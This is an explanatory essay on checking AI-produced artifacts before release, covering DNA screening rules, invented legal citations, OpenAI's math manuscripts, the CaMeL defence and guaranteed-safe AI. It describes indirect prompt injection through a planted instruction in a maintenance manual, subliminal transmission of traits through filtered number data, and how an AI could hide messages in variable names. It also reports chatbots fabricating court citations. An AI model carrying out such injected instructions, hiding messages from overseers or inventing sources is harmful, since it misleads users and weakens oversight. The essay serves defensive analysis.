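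AI protein design tools have made the difference more important because they can rewrite a known protein so that its sequence looks unfamiliar. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and co-authors reported in *Science* that existing screening software did not reliably detect AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After developers updated the software, it flagged on average about 97 percent of the versions that computer predictions rated most likely to still work. The researchers did not make any of the proteins to test those predictions.

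American officials had planned to make a DNA sequence's function part of the screening rules. According to a summary by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 federal framework asked suppliers to try to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they do not come from a regulated organism. Ram reports that this standard was due to take effect on 13 October 2026, and that by 2 October the promised guidance on how to apply it had not appeared. The White House then replaced the framework.

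### What the law requires

American policy on screening DNA orders began with voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The 2024 framework made screening a condition of federal research money. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left suppliers uncertain for a year and a half.

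The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* gives a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must:

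- screen every order above a short minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and the algorithm that identifies them, so it will also face the problem of determining what a sequence does. It will test suppliers and their software with mock attacks, whereas the earlier system relied on suppliers' own assurances. Desktop synthesis machines must not run jobs that a verified screener has not approved. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

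Its main gap is that it doesn't cover purchases made with money from other sources, so private laboratories and companies can still buy from a supplier that screens nothing. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University also points out that the policy covers only new machines, not the many already in laboratories. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening, but doubts that NIST will get the funds to do the work in time.

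Only Congress can require screening of the whole market. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports on a June 2026 letter that called for mandatory screening and record-keeping, and whose signatories included researchers and former White House officials. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier, whether or not the buyer has federal money. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed such legislation. They have a commercial reason to, since they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

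British government guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to screen orders and buyers to choose suppliers that do, but it is not legally binding. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding duties as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

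### A world model for DNA

Dalrymple and colleagues include DNA screening among their examples of guaranteed-safe AI. An AI "bioengineering agent" would verify, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative bound. The specification requires the system to refuse sequences that could be used to make pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and to accept those that could benefit health. The paper describes the world model only as "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology".

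For the bracket, two formulas and a few numbers were enough. A world model for DNA would have to contain at least:

- what molecule the sequence produces, and its shape;
- what that molecule does in the organism that receives it, which the buyer chooses;
- what follows for people who are exposed to it;
- what other material the buyer has, or can get, to combine with it;
- what the buyer intends, and how carefully the laboratory works.

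Biologists can study the first three, but their predictions are much less reliable than an engineer's calculation of the stress in a plate. The last two are facts about the buyer, which no analysis of the molecule can reveal. The phrase in the paper covers at most the first three.

The two halves of the specification can also conflict. A vaccine laboratory may need part of the virus it works against, so the same sequence could both cause harm and improve health. If "could be used" means any use by anyone, a sound gate must refuse the laboratory's order, just as it would have to refuse the compiler.

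A bound on risk avoids this by weighing how likely the harm is. Leaving accidents aside, the risk of one order is roughly

P(the buyer means harm) × P(the buyer succeeds with this sequence)

Suppose the chance that a DNA order leads to deliberate harm must be below one in a billion. If a sequence would give a malicious buyer a one in ten chance of success, the supplier has to show that the chance that the buyer is malicious is below one in 100 million, and no identity check comes close to that. If a malicious buyer's chance of success is itself below one in a billion, the supplier can ignore intentions and check only the sequence. But someone would have to prove that the chance is that small, and researchers disagree about whether this is possible.

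## How do documents and datasets cause harm through those who rely on them?

A document does nothing until somebody reads it and trusts it enough to act, whereas a strand of DNA acts on any cell that takes it up. Suppose an AI agent writes a maintenance manual that gives a pump's maximum pressure as 9 bar, when the correct figure is 6. A technician who follows the manual may burst a pipe, while one who first checks the rating plate on the pump will find the error before it does any harm. In H(a, c), the reader's trust is therefore part of c, the context of use.

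Readers also act on behalf of others. A court that accepts a false statement can bind people who never saw the document, and an AI system may carry out a task using whatever the document contains. Datasets get even less scrutiny during training, because the training program adjusts the model to fit every line, true or false.

### Invented citations in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent decisions that look real. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. The database grew by about five cases a day over that period, though some of the additions may be older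 rulings that Charlotin had not known about earlier.

In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by 28 October in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*. Such counts are not rates, because nobody knows how many filings written with AI were sound or contained unnoticed errors.

People who represent themselves account for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Courts responded unevenly to the lawyers' cases. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000.

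The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca. In 2023, two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT when opposing an airline's motion and cited at least six decisions it had made up. When the court and the airline questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly for standing by the fake decisions.

A lawyer's trust in AI can harm the client. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark case in which a defence lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. When the court demanded an explanation, his response contained another false citation. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, who lost without a trial, and in October she ordered the lawyer to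 pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

A small check before filing would probably have exposed the problem. If the lawyer had looked up 5 of the 60 citations at random, the chance of finding at least one invented case would have been 75 percent, and with 10 it would have been 95 percent. A sample this small is reliable only when many of the citations are fake. If only 1 of the 60 had been fake, the chance of finding it by looking up 10 would have been one in six.

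This check can be run without knowing who will read the brief, because an invented case is an error whoever reads it. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports the firm LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53 percent the cited case did not exist, in 20 percent the quotation was false, and in 26 percent the case was real but the filing misdescribed it. A program with access to the full text of past decisions could catch the first two kinds, or 73 percent of the errors. The share may be lower among errors that nobody has caught, since a missing case is the easiest error for a judge to notice.

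The remaining 26 percent require someone to read the decision and understand it. Using a second AI system for this may not help much. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a Louisiana lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which tools made for lawyers, which search legal sources before they answer, still gave false answers 17 to 33 percent of the time.

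A false brief usually has to persuade a judge before it affects anyone outside the case, but judges use the same AI tools, and their orders take effect as soon as they are issued. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) recounts how a federal judge in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law that restricted teaching about diversity in public schools. A law clerk had used an AI tool, and the order cited an appeal decision that does not exist, quoted passages that are not in the law, and relied on statements from fictitious people. The judge called the errors clerical. In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, cancelled the preliminary injunction in the case, and ordered that another judge take over.

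### 722 mathematical manuscripts

A check at release can be much stronger in mathematics than in law, because a computer can verify a proof completely. A valid proof is also valid for every reader, so the check does not depend on how the proof will be used.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company was also sharing Lean versions of many of the proofs, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. The share was still about 42 percent in late November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) appeared.

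Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after release. One contained a sign error that broke its central argument, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more to repair proofs and clarify assumptions. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

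The two dependent manuscripts are a small example of harm through reliance. They used a false result, so they were flawed even if their own steps were correct. A mathematician who builds on one of the remaining unverified results takes the same risk, and may not learn of a later correction. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that OpenAI keeps earlier versions public and records each correction as a new version. This helps readers who return to the repository.

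Lean would have rejected the faulty step, so requiring a Lean proof before release would have stopped all three. It would also have held back more than half of the main results, most of which may well be correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but worries about the ones without a Lean version. Two months earlier, OpenAI had published ten results, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks that in October the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

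Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and the number of failures affects how far a reader should trust an unverified success. If, to use invented numbers, the model solved 350 problems and falsely claimed to have solved 1 percent of the other 3,650, about 37 of its 387 claimed proofs would be false. That is nearly 10 percent, even though the model rarely makes a false claim about any given problem.

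Where a Lean proof exists, a reader still has to compare the Lean statement with the English one. Suppose a manuscript claims that a tank with a 95 cm limit never exceeds it, and that the Lean version states this as

95 − level ≥ 0

If the level can be fractional or negative, this is the right statement. But if it is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean's subtraction never goes below zero, so 95 − 97 is 0. The inequality then holds for every level, and Lean accepts a proof that applies even to an overflowing tank.

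Lean also cannot establish that a result is new or valuable. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that mathematicians must still examine the findings and their assumptions. A release check does not measure the time this takes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through 30 manuscripts near his speciality. He found seven of them relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

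### Text that instructs the model reading it

A language model receives a document's text and the user's request in the same form, as words, so it may treat a sentence in the document as an instruction. Planting such a sentence on purpose is called *indirect prompt injection*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) illustrates the attack with an instruction planted in a database, where it stays until an agent reads the record, and explains that it can then spread from one agent to another. The paper also cites research that found such text on public web pages.

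A maintenance manual can contain an instruction planted for AI systems and still be accurate in every sentence a technician would use, so it harms nobody who reads it on paper. A check at release could search for sentences addressed to an AI system, but it would also flag security textbooks that quote them as examples. An attacker can avoid the search by phrasing the instruction as ordinary advice. The same wording may also work on one model but not another, so to judge the risk, the inspector would need to know which models will read the manual and what tools they will have.

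In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors proposed CaMeL, a defence on the reader's side. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of steps. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs. A separate interpreter runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a check on individual tool calls, based on the origin of the data and the context. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports that on AgentDojo, a standard test of attacks on agents, CaMeL was much more secure than several common defences, with a modest loss of usefulness.

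Suppose a plant manager asks an assistant of this kind to summarise the manual and e-mail the summary to the site engineer. The program has three steps:

1. read the manual;
2. have the second model summarise it;
3. send the summary to the engineer.

If an attacker adds an instruction to the manual to send the plant's passwords to a stranger, the attack fails because the first model fixed the steps and the recipient before anyone opened the manual. But an added instruction to give the maximum pressure as 9 bar can succeed. The second model writes the false figure into the summary, the interpreter confirms that the summary may go to the engineer, and the engineer reads "9 bar" in a message from a trusted assistant.

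Debenedetti et al. say that CaMeL does not defend against this kind of attack, which changes only text and does not affect which actions the agent takes or where data goes. Their example is an assistant that an attacker induces to summarise an e-mail wrongly. The exclusion is reasonable for a system that protects actions, but it matters more when the agent's product is itself a document. The false summary is then a new artifact, and its effects depend on the engineer's trust, as the manual's did.

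### Subliminal learning

The planted instruction was visible to someone who knew what to look for, but data can also influence a model without any such visible content. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and co-authors found that a model can pass a trait to another model through lists of numbers that have nothing to do with the trait.

The experiment uses two copies of the same model. The researchers give one copy, the *teacher*, a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers train the second copy, the *student*, on the filtered numbers without showing it the instruction about owls, and then ask for its favourite animal. In the original study, the student chose owls more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12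 percent before training.

Cloud and co-authors saw the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. They also tested a teacher that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions after being trained on insecure code. Its students became more likely to give such answers too, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the students' training data.

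*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with openly available models. It found the effect for more animals than the original study had, but also found that the effect was fragile. Each dataset contained 10,000 generated lists of numbers, and each student was asked 50 questions, 100 times each. The table shows one of these students, a version of Alibaba's Qwen model whose teacher loved wolves. A *system prompt* is the standing text that precedes a conversation, such as a sentence telling the model its name.

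| Student | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| After training, asked with the system prompt used in training | 50.4% |
| After training, asked with a different system prompt | 19.9% |
| After training, asked with no system prompt | 12.9% |

The training method also mattered. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that needs relatively little compute. It keeps the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) fixed and learns a small adjustment to add to them. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adjustments and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It never appeared for dolphins or in Meta's Llama 3.1. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They could not test this on the OpenAI models in which Cloud and co-authors reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does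 not disclose how its customers' training works.

### Why the student needs the same starting point

Cloud and co-authors did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models, the general models that developers train further for particular uses. A model with only two weights, *u* and *v*, both starting at 0, shows why this can happen. The model's tendency to answer "owl" equals *u*, and its tendency to pick high numbers equals *u* + *v*.

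Somebody trains the teacher to prefer owls, which raises *u* to 0.1. As a side effect, the teacher's tendency to pick high numbers also rises to 0.1. The student starts with both weights at 0 and trains only to copy the teacher's numbers, which requires *u* + *v* = 0.1. The two weights affect the numbers equally, so training raises each to 0.05. The student now leans towards owls by 0.05, although its training data contained nothing about animals.

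The two weights might do other things in a student with a different base model. If the student's tendency to answer "owl" equals *u* − *v*, the same training gives 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, and the numbers have no effect on its answers about animals.

Cloud and co-authors proved a general version for neural networks. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the table of numbers (a matrix) that describes how the model's outputs on the training inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the untrained student's by JΔ. One small training step of size η, in which the student copies those outputs, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the two changes is

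Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The overlap is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training inputs are about. If the overlap is above zero and Δ was a training step towards the trait, the student also gains some of the trait. The argument holds only if both models start from the same weights, since otherwise the student's J differs from the teacher's and the overlap can have either sign.

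The theorem covers a single small training step and gives no minimum size for the effect. It is therefore compatible with the finding that the trait disappears after full training, which takes many steps on sampled text. The theorem helps explain the effect, but a developer can't use it to predict how much of a trait a particular student will pick up.

### Why filtering the data fails

A content filter finds nothing to remove because these datasets contain no material about the trait. Cloud et al. also asked language models to detect the trait in the numbers, but the models failed. The signal is in which numbers the teacher model chose, and each number on its own looks random.

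Simon Schrodi and co-authors, whose work Nief and colleagues summarise, found the signal in the few places where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits. When the researchers excluded those places from training, the effect vanished. So a filter can work, but it has to compare the teacher's predictions with the student's, and a dataset's publisher may not know which models others will train on it.

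Subliminal learning is the clearest experimental case of an artifact that looks harmless and acts only when someone uses it. After the Ariane 5 accident, investigators had to reconstruct why the same software had been safe on one rocket and not on another. In subliminal learning experiments, researchers can hold the data fixed and change only the conditions of use. The wolf lists raised the same student's preference for wolves from 8.9 percent to either 50.4 or 12.9 percent, depending on the text that preceded the question. An inspector who read all 10,000 lists would have found only numbers. A preference for wolves is harmless, and nobody has shown that the effect has caused damage outside a laboratory.

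A producer can still release the data with a note of which model generated it and with what instructions. A developer who plans to use the same base model would then know to compare the two models' predictions before training.

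## Can the gate's world model include what others will do with the artifact?

The pump-control library flooded the dairy because of a sensor the pump firm didn't know about. An obvious remedy is to include the library's later users in the gate's world model, along with the pump and the tank. The definition of guaranteed-safe AI already requires this, and its advocates have worked out how a proof could deal with people whose actions nobody can predict.

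### What the definition requires

Dalrymple and colleagues set three criteria for a guaranteed-safe system. The specification should express how much risk society accepts, and the verifier must give a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, allowing for too many possibilities rather than too few.

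The "environment" includes other people, since the dairy's engineer is part of the surroundings in which the library has its effects. The word "relevant" limits what the world model must include. The model can leave out the dairy if the specification requires only that `fill_to` never writes outside its own memory, but it has to cover sensors, valves and engineers if the specification requires that no floor gets flooded. A producer can therefore meet the criterion easily by specifying less, but the guarantee then no longer covers floods.

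An appendix to the same paper defines harm in a way that can apply to other people's actions as well as the producer's. Every outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation has a default utility, the level people would normally expect. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a dry floor at the dairy has utility 0.9, a flooded one 0.3, and the default is 0.8. Releasing the library led to the flood, which is below the default, and withholding it would have kept the floor dry, so the release caused harm. The engineer's decision to install the library also meets the definition, which allows harm to have more than one cause.

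Applying this at release would require knowing what the engineer would have done with the library and without it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that covering an event's downstream implications in a complex world model is, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

### People as a set of allowed behaviours

They propose modeling people by *nondeterminism*. The world model lists what each person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof must hold for every combination of those choices. The formal definition allows this because, given the current state of the world and an action, a world model returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, rather than a single distribution.

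For the library, suppose the pump raises the level by at most 0.5 cm a second and the tank's rim is at 100 cm. `fill_to` closes the valve at the first reading that reaches the target. In the worst case the level is just short of the target at one reading and keeps rising until the next, so

highest level = target + 0.5 × seconds between readings

The engineer chooses the target and the sensor. The verifier has to show that, with every allowed choice, the level never exceeds 100 cm.

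| Longest time between readings | Highest target | Highest level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 90 cm | 90.5 cm | the proof succeeds but doesn't cover the dairy |
| 30 seconds | 90 cm | 105 cm | the proof fails |
| 30 seconds | 85 cm | 100 cm | the proof succeeds and covers the dairy |
| no limit | no limit | no limit | the proof fails |

The third row is the best argument for the approach. Nobody at the pump firm had to know that the dairy exists or guess how many plants have slow sensors. A single proof covers every engineer who stays within the two limits, even if they all make the worst possible choices at once.

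Dalrymple and colleagues add that one system can combine a rigorous model of its engineering parts with a weaker model of its dealings with society. The pump firm could model the tank with exact physics and the engineer with a loose set of possible choices.

They also answer the objection that the world is too complex to model. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, which is possible only if the world can be modeled accurately enough. This argument applies to some deliberate harm, but not to the flood at the dairy, which nobody planned and which didn't take an accurate model to cause. Even for deliberate harm, a verifier has a harder task than an attacker, because it has to rule out every plan that would work and the attacker needs to predict only one.

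Their other reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true and useful, because someone at the dairy could read "a reading every second" and object. But the reply compares ways of checking that all use the same knowledge. It doesn't show that the producer knows enough at release, and the dairy engineer could find out the sensor's interval in a minute.

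### What a wide set and a narrow set cost

The proof must cover every behaviour in the set, so adding behaviours can only make approval harder. Under the third row of the table, no plant may fill its tank above 85 cm, even though plants with fast sensors could safely fill to 99.5 cm.

The pump firm can do better by writing `fill_to` so that it requires the rim height and the sensor's interval, and rejects any target that could cause an overflow. But the engineer types in those numbers. If the set of possible users includes an engineer who mistypes the rim height, or a saboteur who lies about it, the proof fails again. Only a library that never opens the valve passes for every possible user. The compiler failed a sound gate for the same reason.

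A narrow set keeps the library useful, but the producer then has to rely on an assumption about strangers. Let B be the allowed set, and suppose the verifier has shown that the chance of harm is at most δ for every behaviour in B. Then

P(harm) ≤ δ + P(the user's behaviour is outside B)

The verifier can make δ as small as it likes, but it can't do anything about the second term. If δ is one in a million and 2 percent of plants have slower sensors than the proof allows, the bound for a randomly chosen plant is about 2 percent, and the quality of the proof makes almost no difference. If 50 such plants install the library, the chance that at least one of them is outside B is

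1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64 percent

The pump firm could try to measure the second term. If it asked 300 randomly chosen plants about their sensors and all had fast ones, it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 plant in 100 has a slow one, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5 percent. But the surveyed plants are not a random sample of those that later find the library in a public registry, and a saboteur wouldn't answer honestly.

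People also change their behaviour because of the artifact. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without needing its test driver. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, we can no longer infer much from that record about the car's future safety. Similarly, engineers who trust `fill_to` might remove the float switch that used to stop the pump if everything else failed.

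Some human behaviour is easier to model when many people are involved. Suppose 1,000 plants on one water network each fill a tank in a given hour with probability one in ten. If they decide independently, about 100 will fill their tanks, with a standard deviation of 9.5, and more than 150 almost never will. A world model could safely assume a maximum of 150. A purely nondeterministic model has no probabilities, so the proof must also cover the hour in which all 1,000 plants fill their tanks.

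Knowing how users behave on average doesn't help when one person's choice is enough to cause harm. Having a thousand users makes it more likely that one of them sets a target above the rim. Ammann accepts this limit in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She considers the approach less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers smooths out their choices. Her examples of a good fit include electrical grids and supply chains.

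### Thirty days and three years

The bound (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gave a tank program 92 percent for one day of operation at one step a second, is more revealing when the steps are days of use. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 on any given day. If the verifier has proved that the library meets its specification for n days, the chance that it does so in reality is at least:

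| Period of use | Steps | Guaranteed chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 99.9% |
| 30 days | 30 | 97% |
| 1 year | 365 | 69% |
| 3 years | 1,095 | 33% |
| 3 years at 50 plants | 54,750 | practically 0 |

An action gate that approves a two-minute valve command needs only the first row, so a world model of this quality is good enough for it. A release gate needs one of the last two rows. To guarantee 99 percent over three years, the world model could be wrong on at most about one day in 109,000 for one plant, or one in 5.4 million for 50 plants.

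These are minimum figures, so the real record could be far better than 33 percent, but the producer would need other evidence for that assurance, such as years of experience with similar software.

The formula also requires that the chance of an error on each day be at most ε, given that all the earlier days went well. If the producer knows only that each day's overall chance is at most ε, the guaranteed figure is 1 − nε. That is still 97 percent for 30 days, but it falls below zero for 1,095 days, so the proof guarantees nothing over that period.

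Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a shorter period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless someone has verified it again. For a released library, this would mean an expiry date in the code. But renewal by itself doesn't improve the odds. Three years contain 36.5 periods of 30 days, and 0.97 raised to that power is 33 percent again. Renewal helps only if the new check uses information the old one lacked, such as a report that one plant's sensor is slow.

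Ammann describes a design that makes short-period guarantees more useful. An advanced controller runs the system while a simple, trusted one stands by. The verifier has to show only that for the next two steps or so, the system will stay in a state from which the simple controller can recover, not that the advanced controller is safe forever. For a tank, the simple controller closes the valve, so the state is recoverable as long as the tank has room for whatever flows in before the valve shuts. Ammann concludes that the approach would be useful even if nobody could give guarantees for long periods. That holds for a plant whose operator runs both controllers, but when the pump firm uploads a library, it has no controller standing by, and any protection has to come from the file itself.

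The dairy also shows that a small daily chance of error can be the wrong way to model the risk. Its sensor was slow from the first day onward. A library can run without fault for ten years in one plant and cause a flood on its first morning in the next, so the risk of this kind of error depends on how many places use the artifact and hardly at all on how long they use it.

### Dickson's objections

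Ammann calls a 2024 essay by Andrew Dickson one of the two most substantive critiques of guaranteed-safe AI. Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that biology and society have no complete set of rules that a proof could start from. Guarantees would therefore cover only simplified and uncertain models of the world, and at best for short periods. His example is the computer that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers proved that its software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing.

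The essay also describes the approach as promising zero failures. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this is inaccurate, because the specification may itself include probabilities of harmful outcomes. He is right about the 2024 paper, whose definition accepts a bound on a probability, and even an estimate that only approaches the right value with more computation. Ammann likewise points out that a model can be accurate without being exact.

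This reply answers Dickson's point about physics better than his point about people. One of his examples is a chatbot's answer, which is an artifact just as the maintenance manual and the library are. Its reader may post it online, put it in a speech or email it to anybody in the world, so whoever builds the world model can't tell whose minds to include. Ammann largely agrees with him on this point, since she doesn't consider the approach promising for building safe chatbots.

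The two sides disagree most directly about DNA. Dickson thinks that predicting whether a new virus would harm people requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over years, which is far beyond present science. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction would require this. To show that a virus can't infect people, she says, it is enough to check each protein the virus makes against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair would let the virus in. If the virus made 30 proteins and human cells carried 3,000 different ones on their surface (both invented figures), that would mean 90,000 checks, each on a patch of membrane about 200 nanometres across.

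Her check is conservative, and she acknowledges that it would also reject some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells too. To let some of these therapies through, she would build a collection of antibodies, each able to neutralise one of the suspicious proteins, and refuse only the sequences for which no antibody works. She calls this a sketch and says it is too hard for current capabilities.

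The idea is attractive for a release gate because it does not require a model of the buyer. A virus has to enter cells to infect anybody, whatever the buyer intends and however careful the laboratory is, so a check on entry covers every buyer. A world model can ignore people's choices when every harmful choice depends on one step that the gate can inspect. But there are usually other routes to harm. Proteins can poison people without any virus, for instance, and the pump library has no such step, since the same few lines of code can fill a tank correctly or overfill it.

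Omohundro avoids the modelling problem in another way. In his comment on Ammann's post, he says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that works out which DNA sequences are safe. They assume a list of permitted sequences, approved for example by a biosafety board, and want a proof that a synthesis machine will make nothing else. That property is provable and useful, but the board has to judge the future effects, and the verifier checks only that the machine makes what the board approved. The list would also have to grow continually, because there are 4⁵⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sequences of 50 letters, and nearly everything a researcher might want to order would start out forbidden.

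He argues that engineers should design systems to be verifiable and refuse whatever lacks a proof. That principle doesn't help with an artifact like `fill_to`, whose proof was valid but assumed the wrong surroundings.

### Unknown flaws in other people's systems

A commenter on Dickson's essay grants that programmers can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, and perhaps even that it withstands every attack on its own behaviour. But the commenter doubts that anybody can prove that the program will never set off an unknown flaw in a database server somewhere on the internet through a sequence of ordinary requests. To state that requirement, programmers would need to know every way the rest of the world can break.

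The supplier's server that crashed on long numbers was a case of this kind, and it showed that a monitor watching only the library can't detect the violation. A proof could use nondeterminism to treat the servers as a set and cover every one of them. However, for any message the library might send, somebody could have written a server that crashes on it, so a proof that covers all possible servers can approve only a library that never sends anything.

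The proof becomes possible if the set contains only servers that handle every message allowed by a published standard. The pump firm then proves that its library sends only messages the standard allows. If a server crashes anyway, it was outside the set, and its owner is responsible for fixing the flaw. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, and roughly how most of the internet works. The server has still crashed, though, so the commenter is right about the unconditional claim. The proof gives only a conditional guarantee, like the assume-guarantee contracts that engineers use for components.

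Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection more broadly under Ammann's post, calling it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible. An over-approximation is vacuous if it allows so much that nothing useful follows from it. His claim is too pessimistic about tanks and pumps, because the third row of the table is sound and still lets people fill tanks, but it seems correct about everybody who might ever use an artifact, since they include the saboteur.

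Another commenter there asked how anyone could over-approximate human psychology to make sure that an AI system doesn't manipulate the people who use it. One answer was to assume that nobody can manipulate a person with fewer than N bits of information, limit each use of the AI to conveying at most one bit, and allow at most N uses. The person who suggested this admits that nobody knows a good value for N.

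The one-bit limit comes from Ammann's answer to the worry that an AI could hide messages in its work. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and that no other solution is, the AI can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where many solutions are acceptable, one can instead limit how much information the AI's choice among them carries. For example, if a program has 100 variables and the AI may pick either of two names for each, the names can carry 100 bits, enough for a hidden message of about 12 characters. A gate that assigned the names itself would close this channel.

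A specification that fixes everything the library does helps against planted flaws, because the agent has no room to add a line that ignores the sensor after a certain date. It doesn't help against honest mistakes in the specification or against misuse. If the specification sets a 95 cm limit for the 80 cm tank, even the only correct program will overflow the tank, and a saboteur can use a program that contains no hidden message.

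### Bounding harm across plausible theories

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 paper, works on an alternative that keeps the probabilities nondeterminism discards. That year, he and other co-authors proposed bounding the chance that an action causes harm by considering every theory of the world that remains plausible given the evidence.

The starting point is the Bayesian *posterior*, the weight each theory deserves given the data. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes it as proportional to the probability of the data under the theory, multiplied by a prior weight that favours simpler theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior weight.

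For example, suppose there are three equally simple theories of how often the pump library floods a plant that installs it, and the pump firm hears from plants that have used the library without a flood.

| Theory: the library floods | Weight with no reports | Weight after 100 good reports | Weight after 500 good reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 plant in 1,000 | 33% | 87% | 99.99% |
| 1 plant in 50 | 33% | 13% | 0.007% |
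| 1 plant in 5 | 33% | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Under the first theory, for example, the probability of 100 good reports is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90 percent, and under the second it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13 percent. Dividing each theory's probability by the sum of all three gives the weights in the third column.

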